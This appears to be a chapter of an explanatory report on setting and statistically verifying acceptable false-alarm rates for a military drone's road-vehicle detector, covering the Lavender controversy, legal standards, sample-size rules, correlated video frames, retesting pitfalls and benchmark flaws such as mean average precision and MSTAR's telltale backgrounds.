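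In its response to the *Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that analysts must independently verify every target, but the officers said that the only check for junior targets was whether the person was male. The IDF did not confirm or dispute the 90 percent figure in its response. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

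### Better than a person, or as low as feasible

The senior officer's remark about the grieving soldier resembles an argument the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made. He argues that soldiers commit crimes and make mistakes out of fear, anger and haste, and that a machine need not be perfect to do better. In the version IEEE Spectrum printed, he says a robot that obeys the law of war better than humans do would save noncombatant lives, and that there may even be "a moral imperative for its use". He accepts that a ban would be right if such machines could not reduce civilian casualties. On this view, an error rate is acceptable if it is no worse than a trained person's.

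This standard has the advantage of being testable. An evaluator can give analysts and the detector the same vehicles and compare their false-alarm rates at the same recall, much as one can compare the measured accuracy of soldiers and software in the Pentagon's Project Maven. The analysts should work under the conditions of the actual job. Testing tired analysts on blurred video, or giving them two seconds per vehicle when the job allows two minutes, would make the detector look better by comparison. If analysts will review the detector's flags, the evaluator should compare analysts who use the detector with analysts who don't.

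A detector with a lower error rate than a human analyst can still make more errors because it examines more vehicles. Suppose an analyst examines 100 civilian vehicles a day and misidentifies 2 percent of them, or two vehicles. A detector that examines 980 a day and misidentifies 1 percent will get about ten wrong. A detector may also repeat the same mistake across many drones. Different analysts tend to misidentify different vehicles, but if the software mistakes one model of bread van for a military vehicle, 50 drones running it will all make that mistake.

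Requiring a system only to match human performance also accepts the errors people already make. Forces in Afghanistan mistook civilians for targets so often that matching their performance would be too low a standard.

The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify targets suggests a stricter standard, under which the acceptable error rate is the lowest the army can practically achieve, regardless of how often people err. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) develops a version of this standard for errors discovered only after fielding. He imagines drones that mistakenly kill civilians because the pattern on the victims' traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, causes the software to misidentify them. The testers had included local clothing but not that angle. Kwik treats the first deaths as a genuine accident, but argues that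 once the army can know the cause, the spirit of the law obliges it to take all feasible steps to prevent a repetition. He does not claim that his full procedure is already binding law.

Under this approach, the acceptable rate falls as the army learns how to reduce errors. If most of the road detector's false flags turn out to involve one model of civilian lorry, and the developer could fix this with a few hundred new images, a 1 percent rate that was acceptable in March may no longer be acceptable in June.

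But "feasible" does not give the evaluator a number in advance. The best achievable error rate at night might be 20 percent, and the army would still have to decide whether to use the detector at all. An army can also always reduce false alarms by setting the detector to flag fewer objects. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch notes in its review, specifies that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That is a reasonable reading of "feasible", but it again leaves open how many missed trucks to accept for each civilian spared, which the threshold table could settle only with invented weights.

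### Limits for a campaign and for a single attack

An army could instead set a limit on total harm and calculate the acceptable error rate from it. Ten drones like this one, flying for 60 days, would produce about 5,900 false flags at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If analysts wrongly accepted one in 100 of them and the army attacked each accepted vehicle, it would hit about 59 civilian vehicles. To keep the expected number below 10, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17 percent, or the analysts would have to accept far fewer of the false flags.

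The calculation shows that doubling the number of drones doubles the harm, which a percentage would hide. However, the result depends on guesses about traffic and analysts. If the analysts accept one false flag in 10, the total is about 590. A ceiling also carries a moral danger, because officers may treat it as an allowance. Abraham's sources described something comparable for individual strikes, saying that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted killing up to 20 civilians alongside a junior militant. The IDF replied that it assesses the expected harm for each target individually and not by category. A campaign ceiling is safer as an alarm that halts use of the detector than as permission to continue until the army reaches it.

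Military lawyers are more inclined to leave the matter to the commander. The law requires a reasonable decision on the available information, not certainty. Kwik quotes Ian Henderson, an Australian military lawyer, who wrote that one cannot expect commanders to act only when they are "100 percent certain in all cases". The IDF similarly says that commanders judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, not on its results.

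This flexibility is justified because commanders usually have other evidence. Suppose that, among the vehicles the detector flags, signals staff pick up military radio traffic from 80 percent of the real military trucks but only 5 percent of the civilian vehicles. On the day with 20 trucks, a flag alone is right 65 percent of the time, and a flag with radio traffic about 97 percent. On the day with 2 trucks, a flag with radio traffic is right only about 74 percent of the time. The commander can't work this out from a certified false-alarm rate of 1 percent alone. He also needs the base rate and some assurance that the two kinds of evidence don't fail together.

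Case-by-case judgement is not enough, because somebody has to set the threshold before any commander sees a flag. When commanders handle hundreds of flags a day and approve nearly all of them, their judgements also become a general policy. Kwik notes that the law still requires a minimum of knowledge and active steps to reduce uncertainty where feasible. Callahan wants tests to show that a system can distinguish military from civilian vehicles with "an extremely high degree of confidence", but he does not give the figure an evaluator needs.

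### Attacks on people

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch hold that no error rate would be low enough for some uses. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends new binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated their joint call for a treaty, warning that the world is close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). A review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is expected in November (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

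Testing would still matter under the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because the ban concerns how well users know the error rate more than how high the rate is. A detector with a stable, well-measured error rate of 3 percent might comply with it, while one that scored 0.1 percent in tests but behaved erratically in fog might not.

The objection to targeting people does not depend on the error rate. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", which would be equally true of a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. In its criticism of Lavender, Human Rights Watch also argues that scoring a whole population for signs of militancy creates a presumption that some people are targets, whereas the law presumes that they are civilians.

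Arkin replies that it makes little sense to ban a technology before research has established whether it would protect civilians better than soldiers do. He has a point against critics who object that autonomous weapons kill the wrong people, and a good enough test result ought to change their minds, but no test result would resolve the objection that a machine should not select a person to kill. The US government has not fully taken either side. It has opposed a treaty, and Human Rights Watch points out that the US directive still allows autonomous weapons that target people, subject to a review by senior officials that the Pentagon can waive in cases of urgent military need.

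These proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own. They would not cover a drone that flags objects for an analyst to review, and would not have covered Lavender if, as the IDF maintains, people verified every target. An army that accepted the ban in full would therefore still need to set acceptable error rates for most of the detectors it uses.

### A limit for the road detector

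The provisional limit of 2 percent is too high, because at that rate the detector would flag more civilian vehicles than military trucks on an ordinary day. The evaluator therefore changes the first requirement to a false-alarm rate of no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles, with a recall of at least 90 percent. Civilian lorries need a separate figure because errors on them matter most, and the overall rate could look acceptable only because the detector rarely flags small cars. Before fielding, the army should also compare the detector's performance with that of the army's own analysts, and it should lower the limit if the developer finds a practical way to reduce false alarms.

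The requirement should also record the traffic mix the evaluator assumed, which was 20 military trucks in every 1,000 vehicles. If the enemy switches to driving at night, leaving only 2 in every 1,000 during the day, the detector will still meet the limit, but 85 percent of its flags will be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would reduce that to about 65 percent. A flagged vehicle would still probably not be military, so an analyst could use the flag only as a reason to look more closely.

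## How many test cases a claimed error rate needs

The road detector may now flag no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles, and the evaluator has to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit. Suppose the evaluator runs it on 100 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them. This is weak evidence that the detector meets the limit, because one that wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles would still flag none of the 100 about 13 percent of the time.

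### A test without errors

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that the detector makes no error on n independent civilian vehicles is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. With any higher rate, a clean result would have been less likely than one in twenty, so the evaluator can rule those rates out at 95 percent confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the upper bound:

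upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 vehicles, the bound is just under 3 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound for n cases is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. In smaller samples, the rule overstates the bound. For ten cases without an error, it gives 30 percent, while Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calculates an exact bound of 26 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is roughly 4.6/n.

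The table shows the fewest independent cases that support a claim at 95 percent confidence.

| Claimed error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A test can also be too small for any detector to pass. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the example of a 100-item test meant to show a failure rate below 3 percent at 99 percent confidence. Even a perfect score would not support that claim, which needs at least 152 items.

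The chance that the detector meets the limit depends partly on how good such detectors usually are. The formula leaves that out, so its 95 percent is not that chance. The formula also assumes that testers would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before trusting a report of none. If the drone's log kept only the flags that analysts accepted, a log without errors would be little evidence of the detector's accuracy.

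### Leaving room for errors

Few detectors make no errors. Suppose the developer's figure of 1 percent for the retrained detector comes from 10 false flags on 1,000 civilian vehicles. The upper bound is then about 1.7 percent, so the result does not show that the detector meets the limit. The evaluator likewise needs a lower bound on recall. In Collins's tables, finding 90 of 100 targets gives a lower bound of only about 84 percent. To support a recall of 90 percent, the detector would have to find 96 of the 100 military trucks.

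A detector therefore has to be better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1 percent would get through 299 vehicles without an error 5 percent of the time, as intended. One with half that rate would pass only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would pass 74 percent of the time. So the smallest test that can support a claim will reject many detectors for which the claim is true.

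A larger test that tolerates some errors is fairer to the developer. If the evaluator uses 1,950 civilian vehicles and allows up to 12 false flags, a detector with a true error rate at the limit still passes less than 5 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.5 percent passes about 80 percent of the time. That 80 percent is called the power of the test. The army has to pay for more than six times as many vehicles as in a test that allows no errors.

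If the army also wants a reasonably precise estimate of the error rate, it can use the rule of 30. ISO/IEC (2021) state in their standard for testing biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, that 30 errors are enough to be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the measured one. For a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles, the test would need about 3,000 such vehicles, and the range for the true rate would be 0.7 to 1.3 percent. Iyer warns against reading the rule as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors occur, because the size of the test would then be unknown in advance.

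Stricter limits require many more test cases. Suppose the army wanted the system to falsely flag at most one civilian vehicle every ten days, perhaps because it had few analysts to check the flags. With 980 civilian vehicles a day, that is one in 9,800, or about 0.01 percent. The evaluator would need to test the system on about 29,400 independent civilian vehicles without a single error, which is as many as pass the drone in 30 days.

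### Why video frames are not independent cases

The drone records 30 images a second, so a developer could collect 29,400 images of civilian vehicles in under 17 minutes. But consecutive frames show the same lorry from nearly the same angle in the same light. If the detector is right about the first frame, it will probably be right about the next hundred, so those hundred add little evidence about other lorries.

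Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between results for frames of the same vehicle, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of frames by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases.

Suppose a test uses 3,000 frames showing 30 civilian vehicles, with 100 frames of each, and the correlation between frames of the same vehicle (ρ) is 0.5. The design effect is 50.5, so the frames count as about 59 independent cases. If the system makes no errors, the test supports only a claim that the error rate is below 5 percent. A developer who treated the frames as independent would claim a rate below 0.1 percent. The evaluator would need more vehicles to support a much lower rate, because even an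 unlimited number of frames of the same 30 vehicles would count as only 60 cases.

Biometric testers face the same problem when one person tries a fingerprint reader many times. ISO/IEC point out that testers have sometimes put the number of attempts into formulas meant for the number of people, which is generally not valid because part of the uncertainty shrinks only as the number of people grows. Still, ISO/IEC see little merit in restricting each person to one attempt, since repeated attempts carry some information. An evaluator can likewise keep all the frames, for instance to find the angle at which a lorry starts to look military, as long as the sample size for the error rate is the number of vehicles.

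A test without errors gives no information about whether errors cluster, so the evaluator has to take ρ from an earlier test or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. In that case, the 3,000 frames count as 30 cases and support only "below 10 percent". A simpler method is to score each vehicle once and count a false alarm if the detector flagged it in any frame. This fits the requirement, which limits the share of vehicles flagged, and it removes the need to guess ρ for the frames.

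Passes by the same vehicle can also be correlated. If the same 980 civilian vehicles used the road every day, 30 days of filming would give 29,400 passes but only 980 vehicles. With a correlation of 0.5 between passes by the same vehicle, the 29,400 passes would count as about 1,900 independent cases. A test with no errors would then support a claimed error rate below 0.16 percent, about 15 times the limit of one in 9,800. Different vehicles filmed on the same sunny afternoon also share light and shadow conditions, so a test needs a variety of days as well as vehicles.

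### Comparing the detector with people

To find out whether the detector makes fewer false alarms than the army's analysts, the army has to estimate two error rates, and both estimates are uncertain. Suppose the detector's true rate is 1 percent and the analysts' is 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of reporting one where none exists, the evaluator needs about 2,300 civilian vehicles for the detector and another 2,300 for the analysts. STAT COE's *Dealing with Categorical Data Part 2 of 3*, from a US Air Force centre for test statistics, presents three ways to plan such comparisons, using a missile-targeting system as its example. One of them, the arcsine method, gives about 2,250 vehicles for each group at these rates.

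The evaluator can use fewer vehicles by showing the same ones to the detector and the analysts. This roughly halves the total, and it reduces it further if the detector and the analysts tend to make the same mistakes, because only the vehicles they disagree about affect the comparison. In the extreme case where the analysts also misidentify every vehicle that the detector misidentifies, about 800 vehicles would be enough.

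The analysts' time may cost more than the images. At two minutes a vehicle, 2,300 vehicles take about 77 hours. One analyst could do this in two weeks, but the result would then depend on whether that analyst was unusually careful or tired. Judgements by the same person are correlated, much as frames of the same lorry are, so the evaluator should spread the work over many analysts.

### Separate samples for important subgroups

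Ambulances make up 5 of the 980 civilian vehicles on the road each day, so a sample of 299 vehicles from ordinary traffic would include only one or two. Even if the detector handled two ambulances correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for ambulances would be 78 percent.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety researchers apply the rule of three separately to subgroups such as age groups. For the road detector, the requirement to withhold the flag and show an alert for 99 percent of vehicles with a visible emblem needs a test on at least 299 such vehicles. The requirement to show an alert for at least 95 percent of people near a flagged truck needs at least 59 people, and the requirement for 90 percent recall on military trucks needs at least 29 trucks. These minimums are enough only if the detector makes no errors, and the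 evaluator will have to look for most of the cases deliberately. At five ambulances a day, collecting 299 would take 60 days, and many would be repeat sightings of the same ambulance.

Weather, viewing angle and terrain further multiply the number of test cases needed. Two settings of each give eight combinations, and a separate claim of "below 1 percent" for each combination would take at least 2,392 civilian vehicles in total. If a detector must pass all eight tests and has an 80 percent chance of passing each, it has only about a 17 percent chance of passing them all. An evaluator who adds subgroups without enlarging the sample for each will therefore fail more good detectors.

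Higdon criticises the usual practice of changing one condition at a time because it can't show what happens when conditions combine, such as when camouflage and earth walls hide a vehicle together. He proposes a factorial design, which tests combinations of conditions. Two settings each for weather, angle and terrain give eight combinations. If the evaluator films 100 vehicles in each, 400 are in good weather and 400 in bad, and the same 800 also divide evenly by angle and by terrain. A statistical model (logistic regression) then estimates the effect of each condition from all 800. Higdon found that these methods improved accuracy and efficiency, but he tested them on simulated results. If the evaluator leaves out some combinations to save money, the estimates for them depend on the assumption that the conditions don't interact in unexpected ways.

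A test sample, however large, covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the main difficulties of testing AI components. For example, a test on 29,400 dry vehicles can't support a claim about vehicles covered in mud.

### Testing until the detector passes

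A detector with an error rate exactly at the 1 percent limit has a 5 percent chance of making no errors on a test of 299 vehicles. If the developer can try again with new vehicles after each failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to 23 percent in five attempts and 40 percent in ten. A report that describes only the last attempt would look the same as a report on a detector that passed the first time.

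Repeated testing can be hard to spot. A developer might train ten slightly different versions, test them all and submit the one that passed. Testers might blame glare for a bad result and discard a recording they would have kept if the result had been good. ISO/IEC allow testers to exclude data only for causes that they specified in advance and that do not depend on the scores. Reusing the same vehicles is worse, because a developer who learns which ones the detector got wrong can correct those errors without improving the detector on the road.

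An evaluator may have good reason to test a detector again, especially after the developer has fixed a fault. The evaluator can allow for this by deciding beforehand how many attempts to permit and dividing the 5 percent risk of a wrong acceptance among them. With five attempts, each has to meet the limit at 99 percent confidence, which takes 459 vehicles without an error instead of 299. The chance of accepting a detector whose versions all exceed the limit then stays below 5 percent. Each attempt needs new vehicles, and the army should see the results of every attempt.

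### Ways to need fewer cases

A sequential test lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each vehicle, the evaluator calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at the 1 percent limit than at an acceptable error rate, say 0.5 percent. The detector passes if this ratio falls below one boundary and fails if it rises above another. Under a standard version of the rule, the detector would pass after 551 vehicles without an error, and each false flag would add about 139 vehicles. It would fail if it made three false flags among the first 100 vehicles.

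On average, this sequential test would need roughly 1,300 vehicles for a detector with a true rate of 0.5 percent and roughly 800 for one at the limit, compared with 1,950 in the fixed test with similar error risks. Sequential tests have long been used to demonstrate the reliability that military specifications demand, according to the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2*. Their stopping rules account for the repeated looks at the data, unlike informal retesting, but the evaluator must fix those rules in advance. The vehicles must also arrive in random order. If the testers film small cars first and lorries last, the detector may pass before the test reaches any lorries.

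Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of new cases needed. In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible, the detector must handle 298 civilian vehicles without an error before the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent. That is almost the same number as before. If the detector has already handled 200 civilian vehicles on a similar road without an error, and the evaluator gives them full weight, 98 new error-free cases are enough. At half weight, the evaluator needs 198.

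The saving depends on how similar the old cases are to the new ones. Testers may need to give little weight to footage from another road, and none to footage from before the developer retrained the detector. Testers who avoid an informative prior must still choose among several ways to express ignorance, and the choice affects how many cases they need. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, about 190 clean vehicles are enough instead of 298. Lu's NIST guide, *Estimating Instrument Performance* (2020), describes the choice of prior as both a challenge and an added flexibility.

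Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, go further and argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They warn that cautious upper bounds can mislead when used in later calculations. For example, if a detector made no false flags on 300 vehicles, an army that used the upper bound as its forecast would still expect about 10 a day. Multiplying this by an upper bound on the analysts' mistakes would make the forecast even more pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also describes this problem. That is a good reason to use best estimates for planning. An upper bound that ignores the developer's earlier results is still useful for the pass mark, because the developer can't argue it down.

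An evaluator can also reduce the number of test cases needed by including a higher proportion of difficult ones. Suppose lorries make up a tenth of civilian traffic, and the system falsely flags 10 percent of them but no other civilian vehicles. A sample of 1,000 vehicles from ordinary traffic would contain about 100 lorries. If the evaluator instead tests 500 lorries and 500 other vehicles, then weights each group by its share of real traffic, the overall rate is still 1 percent, but the estimate is as precise as one from 5,000 ordinary vehicles.

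That gain depends on the other vehicles being as easy as the evaluator believed. After weighting, one false flag on a car counts nine times as much as one on a lorry, so a few unexpected false flags on cars would make the estimate much less precise. The weights also have to match the traffic. If lorries rise to a fifth of civilian vehicles, the overall false-alarm rate doubles to 2 percent. ISO/IEC require testers who weight their results this way to report the method. They also recommend reporting the error rate for each group, which would let the army recalculate the overall rate when the traffic changes.

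Lu also recommends recording measurements instead of only passes and failures. For the road detector, these could be the confidence scores. Suppose a test of 300 civilian vehicles produces no false flags at a threshold of 0.6. That threshold looks safer if every vehicle scores below 0.3 as a military truck than if many score 0.58. A curve fitted to the scores could estimate how often a civilian vehicle would exceed 0.6, possibly from fewer vehicles than counting false flags would need. But the estimate depends on the shape of the curve at high scores, where the test has little or no data, and an unfamiliar model of lorry might score 0.9.

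## Benchmark tests on recorded images

Testers usually begin with a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled images with a rule for scoring detectors on them. Most of the work goes into choosing and labelling the images. Even a very large collection is useful only if its images resemble what the drone will film.

### Building the test set

The evaluator first collects images on the road where the army will use the drone or on similar roads. The evaluator uses the same type of camera as the drone and collects the images from 1,000 to 2,000 metres away on many different days.

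Next, two people label each vehicle separately, without seeing the detector's output, and a third settles their disagreements. The evaluator should check the labels against evidence other than the image, such as number plates read from the roadside or the army's record of which trucks it sent, because the labellers may make the same mistakes as the detector. If they both mistake an old green civilian lorry for an army truck, the test will count the detector's false alarm as a hit.

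Labelling military vehicles as civilian can make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose the set contains 2,000 civilian vehicles and 100 military trucks, and the labellers mislabel 10 of the trucks as civilian. A perfect detector would flag those 10 and appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent, half of what the requirement permits.

The evaluator then separates the test images from the training images by place and date. The drone films each vehicle for several seconds, so a random split would put frames of the same lorry in both sets. The detector could then score well even if it were poor at detecting vehicles it wasn't trained on. It is safer to train on footage from one road in March, test on footage from another road in June, and check that no vehicle appears in both.

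The choice of test roads depends on where the army plans to use the drone. If the drone will only ever watch one road, the best test is footage of that road recorded after the training footage. If the army may move it, the evaluator needs footage of roads the developer has never filmed, because a detector can learn the shadows and potholes of a familiar road.

The evaluator withholds this independent test set from the developer, including the labels and the list of vehicles the detector got wrong. After the test, the evaluator reports results by class and condition as well as overall. Suppose the set contains 1,000 civilian vehicles, including 100 lorries, 25 of which were filmed in low sun. If the detector flags 10 of the civilian vehicles, all of them lorries and 7 of them filmed in low sun, the false-alarm rate is 1 percent overall, 10 percent for lorries and 28 percent for lorries in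 low sun. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 vehicles, but it justifies filming more lorries in low sun.

The report should also list what the test set lacks, such as ambulances beyond 1,500 metres or vehicles covered in mud. An army may not want to publish this list, since an enemy could use it to choose when and how to move. But the commanders and analysts who rely on the detector need the list, as do the officials who decide whether to field the detector.

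### The Pentagon's four kinds of data set

The Department of Defense requires a similar separation in Manual 5000.101, its rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, which took effect in December 2024. The manual distinguishes four kinds of data set.

| Data set | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the detector | Yes |
| Validation | Check how well it is learning and adjust the settings of the learning process | Yes |
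| Test | Assess the finished detector's capabilities and limits | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Assess how the detector performs on new data that represent real operations | No |

A supplier can therefore truthfully quote a "test score" from images it has had on its own computers for months. A buyer should ask whether the score comes from the shared test set or the independent one. The manual adds to the confusion because a later paragraph requires testers to withhold "the test datasets" without specifying which kind.

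The independent test set must have "no common instance" with the other three sets. It should contain both familiar and new kinds of examples, allow for faulty inputs, and grow more comprehensive over time. But if an "instance" means an image, two frames of the same lorry taken a tenth of a second apart count as different instances, so a developer could train on one and the evaluator could test on the other. To keep the test independent, an evaluator should also split the data by vehicle, place and date.

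Testers must also have access to the training data so they can look for such overlaps. The manual warns that training a model several times on the same data can produce different models, so a benchmark score applies only to the version the evaluator tested. If the developer compresses the road detector to fit the drone's onboard computer, the evaluator should run the benchmark again on the compressed version.

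The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the road detector does. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", and the department intends to update it once test procedures for these mature. The manual's procedures would therefore cover software that detects a truck in an image, but not a language model that ranks the truck as a target. Military Times reported during the 2026 war with Iran that the Maven Smart System used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

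The manual was still in force in July 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, included it then with its original date and no recorded changes.

### Covering combinations of operating conditions

To build a test set that represents real operations, the evaluator needs a list of the conditions that could change the detector's performance. Zhou and colleagues want radar recognition systems to cope with changes in the target (such as its pose or moving parts), environmental effects (such as partial concealment), deliberate interference, and unfamiliar sensors and types of target. For the road detector, the evaluator might ask drone pilots when vehicles are hard to see, ask truck crews how they load and cover their vehicles, and check weather records for the months of intended use.

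Conditions also need testing in combination, as Higdon recommended. The manual defines combinatorial testing as a technique for testing all possible interactions of a system's inputs. Testing every combination is practical for a few conditions, but ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations.

Pairwise testing takes fewer filming sessions than testing every combination, because it only requires each pair of settings from different conditions to occur together at least once. Suppose the evaluator varies light, distance, viewing angle and concealment for the road detector, with two settings for each. That gives 16 combinations, but five filming sessions are enough to cover every pair.

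| Session | Light | Distance | Viewing angle | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overcast | Near | Side | Open road |
| 2 | Overcast | Far | Front | Partly behind trees |
| 3 | Low sun | Near | Front | Partly behind trees |
| 4 | Low sun | Far | Side | Partly behind trees |
| 5 | Low sun | Far | Front | Open road |

Low sun, for example, occurs with both distances, both angles and both kinds of concealment. If the evaluator films 299 civilian vehicles in each session, the plan's five sessions require 1,495 vehicles, compared with 4,784 for all 16 combinations. The saving increases with the number of conditions, and six sessions can cover every pair of settings for ten conditions with two settings each.

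Pairwise testing assumes that most failures need no more than two conditions to coincide. This plan omits what is probably the hardest case, a distant lorry filmed from the front, in low sun and partly behind trees. The evaluator should add it as a sixth session. Each session also needs enough ambulances and other rare vehicles for a separate estimate.

The same approach helps with existing footage. The manual suggests judging whether test data are sufficient partly by comparing the interactions in them with those in the operational environment. The four conditions above produce 24 pairs of settings. If the army's archive contains only 21 of them, the evaluator can film the other three or add them to the list of gaps.

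### How mean average precision works

Most published benchmarks for object detectors summarise the result in one number, mean average precision (mAP). The calculation for the label "military truck" has five steps.

1. Collect every box that the detector labelled as a military truck, from all the test images, and sort the boxes by confidence score, highest first.
2. Go down the list and count a box as correct if it overlaps a real military truck by the required amount, often an intersection-over-union of 0.5. A second box on the same truck counts as an error.
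3. After each correct box, calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct.
4. Add up these precision values and divide by the number of real military trucks in the test images. Trucks that the detector never found contribute zero. The result is the average precision for this class.
5. Repeat this for every other class and take the mean.

Benchmarks differ in details such as how they smooth precision values before averaging. Many also repeat the calculation at ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95 and average the results, which gives higher scores to systems that draw tightly fitting boxes.

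Mean average precision lets developers compare designs without first choosing a threshold, but it can rise while the most dangerous confusion gets worse. Suppose a small test set contains four military trucks, and the developer uses it to compare two versions of the road detector.

| Place in the list | Version A's box | Precision so far | Version B's box | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
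| 1 | Military truck | 1/1 | Military truck | 1/1 |
| 2 | Military truck | 2/2 | Military truck | 2/2 |
| 3 | Shed | 2/3 | Military truck | 3/3 |
| 4 | Military truck | 3/4 | Ambulance | 3/4 |
| 5 | Shed | 3/5 | Ambulance | 3/5 |
| 6 | (none) | | Military truck | 4/6 |

Version A has an average precision of (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0) / 4, or 69 percent. Version B has (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/6) / 4, or 92 percent. Version B is better at finding trucks, but it labels two ambulances as military trucks, which version A never does. The calculation counts a false detection the same whether it is on an ambulance or a shed.

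Errors ranked below the last real truck in the list don't affect the score. Version B could label another hundred ambulances as military trucks, with slightly lower confidence, and still score 92 percent. If the army's threshold were low enough, the operator would see all of these false detections.

Averaging over classes can also hide a decline in one class. If a new version of a system scored 10 points lower on ambulances and 2 points higher on each of the other nine classes in a ten-class benchmark, its mAP would rise by 0.8 points. Someone choosing between the versions by mAP alone would pick the one that is worse at recognising ambulances.

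To assess civilian protection, the evaluator needs a confusion matrix, a table that shows how many objects of each true class received each label at the threshold the army will use. The matrix would show the two ambulances that version B labelled as military trucks. A developer can still use mAP to choose between designs, as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the detector meets a limit on false alarms.

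### A radar benchmark with telltale backgrounds

The best-known benchmark in military target recognition is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of radar images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes its design and flaws. Each image is 128 pixels square and has a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The images show vehicles from all sides at one-degree intervals.

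The usual version has ten classes, among them tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a military truck and a bulldozer, but no civilian cars, buses or ambulances. Researchers train a classifier on up to 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed down at 17 degrees and test it on up to 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same 14 individual vehicles, so the standard test measures whether a classifier can recognise the vehicles it was trained on when the radar views them from a slightly different angle.

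Even that may overstate what the classifiers have learned. According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, the backgrounds are so strongly correlated that a classifier can often name the right target when the target is absent from the image. If each vehicle stands on the same patch of ground in the training and test images, the classifier can learn to recognise the ground, which would be useless on a battlefield.

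Some researchers crop the images or cut out the vehicle to remove the background, but they use different sizes, some of which still include background, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers have created more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 versions of the harder tests, which vary the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the amount of concealment. Most leave out SLICY, an object in the set that is not a vehicle. All the researchers know the test images in advance, so none of these tests is independent.

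Classifiers have scored close to 99 percent on the standard ten-class test for years. At that level, a classifier gets about 32 of the 3,203 images wrong, so a new design can score higher by getting a few more images of the same 14 vehicles right. Such small differences are of little use to an army choosing a detector.

The same flaw could easily affect the road detector. If the developer films military trucks at a barracks and civilian vehicles on the road, the detector may learn to associate the barracks' concrete with military vehicles. It would then score well on any test set with the same pattern. The evaluator can check for this by erasing the vehicles from the test images and running the detector again. If the detector still reports military trucks in the barracks images, it is responding to the background. The developer can fix this by filming both kinds of vehicle in the same places,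 which may mean asking the army to drive its trucks on the road.

### A newer benchmark that merged civilian and military vehicles

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) avoided one of MSTAR's problems by using test images that only members of a European defence project can see. No publicly available detector could have trained on these images. The researchers, from several European defence firms and institutes, tested whether detectors trained on civilian images would work in a military setting. They compared six generations of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, and two detectors based on a newer design called DETR.

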